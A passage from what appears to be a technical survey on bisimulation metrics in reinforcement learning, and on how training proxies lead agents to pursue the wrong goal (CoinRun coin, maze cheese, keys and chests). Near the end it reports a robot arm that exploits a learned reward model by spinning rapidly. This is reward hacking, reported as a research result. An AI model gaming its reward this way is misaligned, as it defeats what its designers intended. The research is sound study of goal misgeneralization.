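In a second test, colour and body were unrelated, and CMID again had the highest return in every task. In the cartpole task, it also handled reversals of stronger training correlations. Its performance fell when the training correlation was 99%, but stayed well above that of SVEA alone.

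None of these methods uses a bisimulation metric. Dunion and colleagues did not test DBC, but they write that earlier methods for ignoring distractors, including DBC, do not prevent an encoder from picking up spurious correlations. The exact metric would ignore colour here, but a trained encoder might not. The same is true of the wall that matched the coin in 90% of corridors.

The agents that did badly after the reversal also had the same goal as before, such as keeping the pole upright, but were worse at achieving it. They lost capability, so the experiment is evidence about misleading features but not about misleading goals. CMID would ideally give the coin and the wall separate coordinates and leave the choice between them to the policy. If the coin and the wall always coincided, they would carry the same information, and CMID could not separate them.

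In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) train two models that together reconstruct the image. The task model must predict the reward, and the distractor model must be unable to predict it. This method outperformed DBC on robot tasks with video backgrounds. But it assumes that distractors contain no information about the reward, and the videos were unrelated to the reward, so the experiments did not test what happens when a correlation between the two breaks.

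Their method would probably preserve a proxy. In the coin game, the wall predicts reward, so the distractor model would have to exclude it. Since the two models together must reconstruct the whole image, the task model would have to represent the wall.

Later work has mostly looked at other ways to avoid spurious features. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares boosted decision trees with neural networks in a grid world where the agent must fetch a named ball and ignore a red box. The trees did better wherever the box was placed, while the networks relied heavily on the cells around the ball. The type of learner can therefore affect which features an agent uses, even when the reward is the same.

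In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train in one fixed environment and vary the images by applying random filters and overlaying other pictures. An encoder can learn from this to ignore colours and textures, even those that correlate with reward. But the alterations do not move objects, so a wall beside a coin would still be beside it in every altered image.

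The problem also occurs in agents that call tools such as web search. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) defines a spurious correlation as a cue that makes an agent more likely to call a tool that does not help with the task. A reward for correct answers does not discourage the extra call, because the agent can ignore the search result and still answer correctly, so the habit can survive training. Detecting the habit requires comparing the agent's tool use with and without the cue.

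### Are a few environments enough?

The experiments with several environments separate the features because the proxy varies and the method records which environment each observation came from. The bisimulation condition alone does not separate them, since an encoder can satisfy it while also keeping a feature that is constant throughout training.

Extra environments do not help if the proxy holds in all of them, as with the corridors that differed only in lighting. An agent also cannot always generate the missing variation itself. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) obtains several environments from one task by treating the data from each policy as a separate environment. Changing the policy varies only what the agent's actions can influence, and no policy can move the coin away from the wall.

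Lyle gives a more optimistic answer. Earlier studies found that agents trained by standard methods needed many thousands of environments before they generalized to new ones, but she argues that two or three can be enough to identify the causal structure. Her argument rests on the proof, mentioned earlier, that reward ancestors can be identified in linear systems. The proof assumes that no hidden variable influences the targets, and it sets two conditions on the environments:

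- The environments include an intervention on each variable, or an intervention of a suitable kind on all variables at once. The second option explains how so few environments can suffice.
- No intervention changes the rule that produces the target under study.

Invariant causal prediction does not require knowing which variables an environment changes, so the designer of the coin game does not need to suspect that the wall is a proxy. The wall's position only has to vary between training environments, so it is sensible to randomise as much as possible, including the position of the coin. The method's guarantee does not extend to a network trained on images, for which the evidence consists of experiments like the ones above.

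Even when all the conditions hold, the method finds only the causes of the training reward. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded reaching the wall, the method would keep the wall and drop the coin, and its statistical guarantee would still be valid.

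## Experiments that change or replace the reward

If a bisimulation encoder keeps the causes of the training reward, it should keep different features when only the reward changes. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in the two-dimensional maze where they had also studied noise correlated over time. They trained encoders with Zhang and colleagues' code under two rewards:

- a point reward, which is minus the agent's distance from the point (10, 10) and so depends on both coordinates, x and y
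- a line reward, which is minus the distance |x − x_target| and so depends on x alone

They then varied one coordinate at a time and measured how much the representation changed. Under the line reward, the encoder was much less sensitive to y, although the maze was the same. They conclude that an encoder trained on a narrow reward may fail to represent everything the agent needs for control. (Even an exact metric might keep some of y here. The walls of a maze can make the route to the right x depend on y, and y is then a reward ancestor.)

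The experiment could show this difference because x and y varied independently. If the agent had only ever been on the diagonal, where x = y, and x_target were 10, the distance from (10, 10) would be √2 · |x − 10|. The two rewards would then differ only by a constant factor, and so would their metrics. An encoder trained on one reward would fit the other after rescaling. The reward can select between two features only if they don't always vary together in training.

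### Moving an encoder to a new reward

Zhang and colleagues ran the reverse test, keeping the encoder fixed and changing the reward. They trained DBC on a simulated robot that had to walk, froze the encoder, and trained new policies on its output to make the robot stand and run. The encoder worked for both tasks, as they expected from their argument about reward ancestors. Their theory also predicts that the encoder would not work for a robot that has to pick up objects, though they did not test this. Objects have no effect on a walking reward, so the encoder would ignore them.

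Running and walking depend on the same features of the robot's body, so we can learn little about proxies from success at running. A harder test would be to train the encoder on a reward for reaching walls and then train a new policy to collect coins. The second step was impossible in the worked example with the mistaken reward.

### When the reward never varies

With a constant reward, every state is bisimilar to every other. To see why, let D be the largest on-policy distance between any two states and Δ the largest difference between their rewards. The reward term is at most Δ. The transport term is at most γD, because no earth has to travel farther than D. So D ≤ Δ + γD, which gives

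D ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

If the reward is constant, Δ is zero and so is every distance.

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* proves this bound and points out a danger in the on-policy version, where Δ includes only rewards that the current policy earns. In the coin game, an agent that never reaches a coin receives a reward of 0 everywhere, so the metric for its policy merges all states, whatever the positions of the coin and the wall. The original metric would separate many of these states because it also covers the actions that lead to the coin. An agent that trains its encoder on the on-policy metric may lose the information it needs to find its first reward.

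Rare rewards cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, and draw two states independently from the distribution the agent visits in the long run. Their next states have the same distribution, so the average distance m satisfies m = r + γm, where r is the average difference in reward. It follows that m = r/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 in some states and 0 in the rest, the average distances are:

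| Share of states with a reward | Average difference in reward | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0198 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

Representations can also explode. DBC's transition model may predict representations that lie farther apart than any real ones. These predictions enter the training target, so the encoder spreads its outputs to match, and the next predictions lie even farther apart. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* addresses this by confining all representations to a ball whose diameter is the largest distance the theory allows.

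This was enough in a version of CartPole where the agent earned a reward only while the pole stayed within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC's representations exploded and it failed, while the confined version solved the task. Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock itself out of a valley before it earns any reward, also required a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching states that the agent's transition model predicted badly. Learning was faster and more stable when the encoder also trained on inverse dynamics, predicting the agent's action from the representations before and after it.

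Both additions affect which features the encoder keeps. The curiosity bonus is a reward, so it enters the metric, which then separates states by how predictable they are until the agent has learned to predict them. Inverse dynamics favours features that the agent's actions change. Neither addition depends on what the designer wants. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* warns that an agent may discard information that seems unrelated to its task and then make unsafe decisions in situations it has not seen.

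### Predicted rewards

A remedy from February 2026 replaces the observed rewards with predictions. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, the reward term is the average of

|r̂(s,a) − r̂(t,b)|

where the policy chooses a in state s and b in state t. Each r̂ is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution that a network predicts for that state and action. Training keeps the standard deviation σ above a fixed minimum. Even if both predicted means are zero, two independent draws differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ, so the distances cannot all shrink to zero.

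The full method also adds an exploration bonus based on distances in the same metric. On simulated robot-arm tasks with rare rewards, it succeeded 87.9% of the time at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% of the time at pushing one back. Without this bonus, predicted rewards still gave better results than observed rewards on most of the three tasks tested.

However, the added noise doesn't help to choose between features. If σ is the same everywhere, the noise adds the same 1.13σ to every pair of states with equal means, whether they differ in the coin, in the wall or not at all. The means are more informative because the network learns to predict the discounted sum of the next several rewards, so its predictions can rise before a reward arrives. The longer time span may explain part of the advantage over observed rewards, since the comparison changed both the time span and the noise.

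The paper also suggests that after a few rewards, the network may predict rewards in similar situations. This would speed up learning, but the benefit depends on which situations the network treats as similar. A network that has seen coins only beside walls may predict a reward beside any wall, even if there is no coin. The metric would then treat the wall as a cause of reward until the agent had visited enough walls without coins to correct the prediction.

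### Comparing optimal actions

Other methods remove the reward term altogether. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a comparison of optimal actions:

d*(s,t) = D(π*(s), π*(t)) + γ · W(P^π*(s), P^π*(t))

Here π* is the optimal policy, D measures how much its actions differ between the two states, and W is the transport distance computed using d* itself. This policy similarity metric merges two states if the optimal policy acts alike in both and keeps doing so afterwards. For example, it merges a corridor with a coin worth 1 and a corridor with a coin worth 10, because going forward is best in both.

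Agarwal and colleagues tested the metric on a game in which a block moves right and must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment. The obstacle can be in 26 positions and the floor at 11 heights, giving 286 tasks. The agent trained on 18 of them by imitating optimal play, with an additional loss based on the metric. The training tasks were spread widely over the grid of positions and heights, packed into a narrow part of it, or chosen at random. The table shows the share of the other 268 tasks that agents solved, averaged over 100 runs. All these agents trained on images altered by random filters.

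| Training method | Wide grid | Narrow grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images only | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| With on-policy bisimulation | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| With policy similarity | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

Adding bisimulation made the agents worse. An optimal agent earns its rewards on a similar schedule wherever the obstacle is, so the on-policy metric merges states that are equally far from the start, even though the agent may need to jump in one and keep running in the other. Policy similarity instead merges states that are equally far from the obstacle, which determines when to jump. The original bisimulation metric would not have quite the same problem as the on-policy version, because it also compares what happens if the agent fails to jump.

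The new metric accounts for only part of the gain. Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the encoder learns the distances. For each state, their contrastive loss finds the closest match in another task, pulls the two representations together and pushes the others away. DBC's approach is to match the distances directly. The results on the wide grid were:

| Metric | Distances matched directly | Contrastive loss |
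|---|---|---|
| On-policy bisimulation | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| Policy similarity | 17.5% | 87.0% |

With direct matching, policy similarity did worse than bisimulation. Only policy similarity combined with the new loss did better than using altered images alone.

In another version of the game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles and run into green ones. The random filters now hurt performance, because they taught the agent to ignore colour. Policy similarity did much better on the red tasks, because states that differ in colour have different optimal actions and so keep different representations.

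A linear control task came closer to a test with a proxy. The agent's action was a weighted sum of its inputs, some of which were distractors correlated with the optimal action in training, so a policy could act correctly there by relying on them. Agarwal and colleagues used two training environments and merged states whose distance under the policy similarity metric was almost zero. The resulting policy was close to optimal in new environments with other distractors. Three alternatives, one based on invariant risk minimization, had also solved the training environments perfectly but did very badly in the new ones.

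The method could match states across the two environments because it had the optimal actions in both. The distractors differed between matched states, so an encoder that merged these states had to depend less on the distractors. If the distractors had been related to the state in the same way in both environments, matching would not have reduced this dependence. The agents that failed were still trying to perform the same control task, so they had lost capability rather than changed goals.

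### Optimal for which reward?

The policy similarity metric has no reward term, but it depends on the training reward through the optimal policy π*. If two rewards agree throughout the training support, and no action leads out of it, they have the same optimal policies there. The metric is then the same for both rewards, as the bisimulation metric was in the worked examples, so a designer whose intended goal is coins still gets the same encoder as one whose intended goal is walls.

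Policy similarity can discard more of the intended feature than bisimulation does. In the corridor with a noisy coin sensor, bisimulation gave most weight to the wall and a little to the sensor. The optimal policy depends only on the wall, so policy similarity ignores the sensor altogether. If the wall later stopped predicting the coin, an encoder trained on policy similarity would carry no sensor information to use instead.

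Policy similarity is the better choice in a different case, where a wall brought a bonus of 0.3 whatever the agent did. No decision depended on the wall, but bisimulation still kept information about it, which policy similarity drops.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for new environments that bisimulation doesn't have. If the agent acts in each new state as the optimal policy would in the closest training state, its total discounted disagreement with the optimal policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between the starting state and its closest match. But they note that finding the closest match requires knowing the optimal policy in the new environment. For a level with a coin on a ledge, this means already knowing whether the agent should go to the ledge.

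In practice, the method approximates π* with a learned policy. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no drop in performance in the jumping game when the policy used to compute the metric made the wrong choice up to 40% of the time. However, these errors were random, and the agent still imitated optimal actions. A policy that always heads for the wall makes systematic errors, which would bias the metric towards reaching the wall.

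### Comparing what the agent can control

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, remove the dependence on a task. Their method trains on random actions without any reward, in two stages. It begins with an encoder ψ that keeps just enough information to work out which action led from one state to the next. This encoder is short-sighted. It detects an obstacle right next to the agent, which blocks a move, but not one several steps away. The second stage uses ψ in place of the reward:

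d(s,t) = (1 − c) · ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c · average over actions a of W(P(s,a), P(t,a))

The action-bisimulation metric merges two states if they are alike for immediate control and remain alike after any sequence of actions. It therefore separates states that differ only by an obstacle several steps away, because the obstacle will affect control later.

Rudolph and colleagues confirmed this by adding single obstacles to a grid and measuring how much the representation changed. The short-sighted encoder responded only to obstacles next to the agent, while the final encoder responded to obstacles in a wider region. When the agent was confined to a corridor, the final encoder did not respond to obstacles outside it. Agents that started from the final encoder learned navigation tasks faster than agents that started from the alternatives, and the advantage grew when photographic videos played in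 the background. But on the tasks without videos, the short-sighted encoder did about as well by the end of training.

In the coin game, this method could keep the proxy and lose the goal, because a wall affects control by blocking the agent's movement, while the agent can walk through a coin. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a task is often something the agent cannot control, and that their encoder then leaves it out. They therefore let the encoder change further when the agent trains on the actual reward. This helps if the agent cannot succeed without the missing feature. But if every coin is beside a wall, the agent can earn full reward using the wall that the encoder already represents, so training on the reward does little to make the encoder represent the coin.

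Training without reward can also create proxies. Rudolph and colleagues point out that if a corner of the screen displayed the agent's last action, ψ could read the action from the display and ignore the agent's position. The behaviour that produced the data also matters. Bastankhah and colleagues trained a related inverse-dynamics method on data from policies that partly followed an irrelevant noise variable, and found that the encoder represented the noise more strongly when the policy followed it more closely. Random actions avoid this, but they may never take the agent to the states where two features differ.

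### Keeping only the transitions

*JEPA-Bisim* goes further and puts nothing in place of the reward term. For two stored transitions, it trains the distance between representations w and w′ towards

γ · ‖T(w,a) − T(w′,a′)‖

where T is a learned transition model and a and a′ are the stored actions. The method would merge states with similar futures. As with a constant reward, however, this objective alone would also let all states merge.

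Another loss prevents this collapse by requiring the representations to vary in several directions. The encoder takes its input from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. The direction in which DINOv2's features vary most mainly reflected the background, so the final version of this loss exempts the most variable direction. The encoder therefore removes the background partly because of an assumption about which variation is irrelevant.

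The results support that assumption for backgrounds. In a maze, JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 80% for the same kind of model without the bisimulation encoder. Across five changes to the images, such as new background colours and moving dots, the model without the encoder lost 21.5% of its success rate on average, while JEPA-Bisim's rose slightly. When the task was pushing a T-shaped block, with little training data, the average loss was 47.6% without the encoder and 7.8% for JEPA-Bisim. JEPA-Bisim started from a lower success rate on this task (36% against 48%) but did better on average after the changes. Each figure for a single condition comes from only 50 trials.

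*JEPA-Bisim* also offers a theorem that bounds differences in planning cost by the reward-free distance, assuming that the encoder has bounded outputs and nearly matches this distance. But the only bounded solution is zero everywhere, so an encoder that met the assumption would be close to collapse, which makes the theorem weaker evidence for the method than the experiments are.

The task is specified only after the encoder is trained, using a picture of the desired outcome. The agent plans actions that bring its predicted representation as close as possible to that of the picture. A picture of the agent beside a coin and a wall leaves the same ambiguity as the training levels in the coin game, because the goal could be either the coin or the wall. When the two are in different places, there may be no reachable state that matches the picture completely. The agent's choice then depends on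 how strongly the encoder represents each feature.

### Empowerment

Bastankhah and colleagues learn representations from empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. The agent learns a set of behaviours, or skills. Its empowerment in a state s is

max over p(z|s) of I(Z; S⁺ | s)

where Z is the skill, S⁺ is a later state and I is mutual information, which measures how much the later state reveals about the skill. If two skills lead to different rooms, the room reveals which one the agent used. If both lead to the same room, it reveals nothing. To maximise I, the agent has to find skills with distinguishable outcomes.

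A network learns to predict which skill the agent used from the state where the skill began and the state the agent reached. It encodes these two states separately. The forward representation encodes the starting state and merges states that have the same possible outcomes. The backward representation encodes the state reached and merges states that give the same evidence about which skill led there. Suppose the agent reaches a door that is open or locked at random. The same actions lead to both cases, so the backward representation merges them, but the forward one separates them because an open door gives the agent more options.

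Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts:

- controllable features, which the agent's actions affect
- features that the agent cannot affect but that influence the controllable ones, such as a wall that blocks its path
- everything else, which they call control-irrelevant

Under assumptions that rule out unnecessary information in the policies and representations, both representations provably ignore the control-irrelevant part. They do not always keep everything in the other two parts. In one counterexample, two states differ only in the effects of an action that gives a random mixture of two outcomes. Two other actions each give one of these outcomes with certainty, so the agent never uses the mixed action and both representations merge the states.

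A stronger result holds if the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can reach any two control-relevant states from some third state in a fixed number of steps. The backward representation then separates all control-relevant states and suffices for any reward that depends on them. The reachability condition fails for objects that stay in place throughout a level. If no action moves the coin or the wall, the agent cannot reach a level with the coin on a ledge from a level with the coin beside the wall. The forward representation may still encode the wall, because the wall limits where the agent can go.

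In the maze, a linear predictor could recover both x and y from the learned representation almost perfectly, whereas the bisimulation encoder trained on the line reward had reduced sensitivity to y. In three environments, the representations varied at least about a thousand times more with the control-relevant inputs than with added noise. New policies trained on the frozen representations earned more reward than policies trained on the raw, noisy observations. Bastankhah and colleagues recommend bisimulation when the reward is known, and empowerment for preparing an agent for tasks that are unknown or may change.

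However, a designer may care about features that are irrelevant to control. A traffic light on an empty road doesn't affect how a car moves, but a designer who wants the car to stop at red lights needs the encoder to represent it. A bisimulation encoder would keep the light if the reward penalized running a red one, whereas an empowerment representation that meets the theorem's assumptions would discard it. The same problem arose in Freed and colleagues' reaching task, where the agent could not move the target but had to know its position.

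### Leaving the choice to the policy

If a reward-free encoder keeps both the intended feature and the proxy, later training on the task determines which one the agent pursues. This makes some mistakes easier to repair. A designer who discovers that the agent follows walls can add levels with the coin elsewhere and retrain only the policy. If the encoder had discarded information about the coin, it would need retraining as well.

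Keeping both features does not make the original choice any better, though. On levels where the coin and the wall always coincide, a policy that follows either earns full reward. The encoder can also influence the choice through the scale on which it represents each feature. Suppose that it outputs c for the coin and 3w for the wall, and that a linear model without a constant term learns to predict the reward:

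prediction = θ₁ · c + θ₂ · 3w

In training, c and w are either both 0, with a reward of 0, or both 1, with a reward of 1. Any weights with θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 1 fit this data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero increases θ₂ three times as fast as θ₁, because the wall's input is three times as large, so it ends at θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 0.3. The model then predicts a reward of 0.9 for a wall without a coin and 0.1 for a coin without a wall. If the coin's input were three times as large instead, the two predictions would be reversed.

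## Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. They modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, so that a proxy coincided with the source of reward in training but not in the test. Their agents trained on 100,000 levels per game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and received the correct reward throughout. None of the agents had a bisimulation loss, so what a bisimulation would keep in these games must be deduced from its definition.

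### The coin and the end of the level

When Langosco and colleagues moved the CoinRun coin from the right-hand end to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The experimenters also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. The agents ran into visible coins more often than that, so the coin still had some influence on them, and their networks must have kept some information about it.

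An encoder can match an exact bisimulation of the training levels by using either the coin or the wall to compute the distance to the reward. The metric doesn't determine which one the encoder uses, as in the corridor game from the worked examples.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more randomization helped further. For the exact metric, any share above zero would be enough, because an encoder that located only the wall would treat a coin halfway along as if it were at the end. (The metric might still keep some information about the wall, which stops an agent that has jumped over the coin.)

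The average loss of a trained encoder changes much more gradually. In the corridor game, an encoder that detects only the wall has an expected loss of 0.039 when the coin and the wall disagree in 2% of corridors, compared with 0.5 for one that ignores both. The PPO agents evidently learned from such rare levels, but this doesn't show that an encoder trained on bisimulation distances would.

### The cheese in the corner

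In a maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it in the test, the mouse still went to the corner.

The cheese is always in the same place relative to the maze in these training levels, so an encoder could ignore the cheese and still match the exact metric using only the maze's layout and the mouse's position.

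Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and varied the region's size. Once the region contains two squares, the exact metric has to depend on the cheese's position. If the mouse stands next to one of these squares, cheese on that square can bring a reward at the next step, while cheese on the other may take longer to reach. Yet the agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large, possibly because a mouse can head for the region first and then look for the cheese, losing little reward in training. The metric on these levels also does not constrain how an encoder represents cheese in the opposite corner, where it never appears.

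Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried changing the reward but not the training levels. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave the language model GPT-4 examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, used GPT-4 to compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on the resulting preferences. They resumed training the agent on the original levels with this new reward.

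The method improved test performance for seven sizes of the region and matched ordinary training for three. It did not help when the region had size 1, where the cheese is always in the corner. This agrees with the result that two rewards cannot be told apart if they are equal throughout training. The new reward could penalize running to an empty corner, but the corner was never empty in the original levels.

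Langosco and colleagues also tested a way to distinguish a wrong goal from confusion. In a simple grid world, they calculated how probable a policy's path would be if it came from an agent seeking a particular square, or from a simple rule that chose each move based on what was directly ahead. When the goal had moved and a policy walked efficiently to the goal's old location, the calculated probability that the policy was goal-directed was 0.9999. When the starting point had moved and a policy wandered, the probability was 0.07. This method uses only behaviour, so it cannot show whether the encoder dropped the intended feature or the policy ignored it.

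### The yellow line

In another version of the maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random location. The test replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem).

The exact metric requires an encoder to represent the goal object's location. In training, that object is always a yellow line, so detecting either its colour or its shape gives the same location. The metric doesn't determine which property the encoder should use, or what it should output when a level contains two objects that each have only one of these properties.

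In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this choice with over 1,000 agents. They found that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. The 89% may therefore partly reflect which object the agent could see. They removed this difference with smaller mazes and redrawn objects, and most of 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

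When they replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents preferred the line. A computer image stores separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red values, its green values or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour over shape comes from this arbitrary choice. On a black background, about half the agents preferred a red line and the rest preferred a green one, although their training runs differed only in the random seed.

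The training levels thus allow more goals than the two a designer might think of. The choice of colour channel explained only part of the behaviour, and some agents were very unusual. Of 512 agents that had learned to find a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The agents generally followed the shape of their training goal more than its colour. Their choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and for 90% of held-out pairs these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

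Most of these agents trained on one goal and then on another. They kept their preferences for features of the first goal even when the second goal did not share those features. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. This effect must come from the way the network learns, because the exact metric for the second set of levels is the same whatever the agent learned before.

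### Keys and chests

In the fourth game, the agent collects keys and spends one to open each chest, which earns it a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels the reverse. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

An exact bisimulation would keep both the keys and the chests in the maze. Both are reward ancestors, because moving either one changes how soon the agent can earn a reward. The one-step version in the worked examples did not settle whether to keep the number of chests. In the maze, however, the agent has to walk to each chest, so a count of the keys cannot replace the chests' locations.

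The training levels still do not determine what a spare key is worth. A critic that predicts one point per key is right in training, but with 10 keys and 3 chests it predicts 10 points when the agent can earn only 3. The critic could make this mistake even if the encoder represented every key and chest, so the error lies in how the agent values the keys. Retraining the policy on levels with spare keys could correct it without a new encoder, if the existing encoder also works on these unfamiliar levels.

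Some of the agents' behaviour also suggests a problem with perception. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and agents occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. The exact metric separates a key the agent already holds from one it still has to fetch, because only the first can open a chest immediately.

### Two proxies in the same network

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies. Across 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

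In a further test, agents could pass through the end wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but every agent that reached the wall continued through it (n = 114). The actor had learned to move right, although the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

Both parts received their input from the same convolutional network, so one learned representation supported two different proxies. Someone who knew everything an encoder keeps would therefore still not know which goal the agent pursues. DBC's encoder learns partly from a critic, so it could learn to represent the wall through the critic, regardless of the bisimulation loss.

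No published study appears to have trained a bisimulation encoder on these modified games. The closest is *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL* (2021), which added DBC's loss to PPO on the standard Procgen games. The agents trained on 200 levels and played new ones from the same generator:

| Average return | PPO | PPO with DBC |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8.3 | 7.9 |
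| Maze | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Heist (the basis for keys and chests) | 2.7 | 3.3 |

DBC's loss lowered the average return in 15 of the 16 games. But the test levels followed the same rules as the training levels, so these scores cannot show which goal the agents pursued.

### Proxies that the agent creates

In these games, the experimenters built the proxy into the levels. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent can also create one through its own behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember.

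Suau and colleagues define a representation that must predict rewards and transitions in every state, a condition they describe as analogous to bisimulation. In this maze, the smallest such representation contains the signal and the location. If the condition applies only to states that the trained policy visits, the location is enough after the first step, so the smallest representation omits the signal, which is the cause of the reward, and keeps only the location as a proxy for it.

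They tested this by adding ice that made PPO agents slide from one path to the other. The agents performed worse because they could no longer choose the correct goal, even though they could have walked to the same positions in the original maze.

An exact metric over all states would keep the signal, because the agent could cross between the paths. A trained encoder, however, depends on the transitions the agent has stored. These may include crossings from early exploration, but their share of the data shrinks as the agent settles into its habit.

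### Training on levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to prevent goal misgeneralization by changing which levels the agent trains on. They measure a policy's regret on a level θ, which is how much less it earns than the best possible policy:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected total reward under the true goal. Ordinary training maximizes the average of V over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax regret training instead minimizes the policy's highest regret across levels. In effect, an adversary chooses the levels on which the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable V, and the agent trains on those.

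In their theory, a share α of training levels distinguishes the proxy from the true goal, and this share rises to β in deployment. On each distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the optimum for the true goal. As in the worked examples, ordinary training that stops within ε of the optimum can produce a proxy-seeking policy if α is no larger than ε. In deployment, this policy can fall short by more than βC. If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, a policy that falls at most 0.01 short in training can fall more than 0.45 short in deployment.

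Minimax regret training prevents this. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal, with zero regret, on every level. A policy whose maximum regret is at most ε therefore has regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original training distribution, because the adversary can choose them at any frequency.

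An adversary that looks for low scores could keep choosing a level where the cheese is walled off, which teaches the agent nothing because every policy scores zero. An adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose that level, because the regret there is also zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical approximations in three grid worlds. A mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, find cheese that was usually on a dish, or open chests with keys. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. They compared ordinary training on random levels with two kinds of adversary:

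- Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of levels on which the agent has shown high regret and trains on them repeatedly.
- ACCEL also makes small random changes to these levels, which gives it more levels like them.

With the cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. When ACCEL received the exact maximum score for each level, it was highly robust in all three environments, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

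In practice, the maximum score is usually unknown, so the more realistic versions of the method estimated it from the best score the agent had achieved on a level. This worked badly for keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. On levels with few chests, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so the method underestimates the maximum and therefore the regret.

The designer does not have to know the proxy in advance, but the adversary must be able to produce distinguishing levels, and the reward on those levels must be correct. ACCEL could prevent the failure even if none of the original levels were distinguishing, as long as its changes could create some that were.

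Minimax regret doesn't change the definition of bisimulation. If distinguishing levels already occur, choosing them more often doesn't change the exact metric, but it would change a trained encoder's average loss. In the corridor game, raising the share of mismatches from 1% to 50% would raise the wall encoder's loss from 0.02 to 0.5, the same as that of an encoder that ignores both features. The levels need to stay mixed, though, because if every corridor had either a coin or a wall but never both, the absence of a wall would reveal the coin, and the wall encoder's loss would return to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not use bisimulation losses, so how well the two methods would work together is unknown.

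### Proxies inside a learned reward

In all these games, the agent received the correct reward. In the preference-learning experiments of Tien and colleagues, the proxy could enter the reward itself. Their reward model predicts the chance that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A as

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards. Any feature that differs between preferred and rejected trajectories can help to predict the choice, whether or not it is the reason for it.

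Besides the feeding task described earlier, they trained a robot arm to reach a target. The reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but an arm trained on it folded up and spun rapidly. It succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the arm could collect a large learned reward by spinning much faster than any example in the data.

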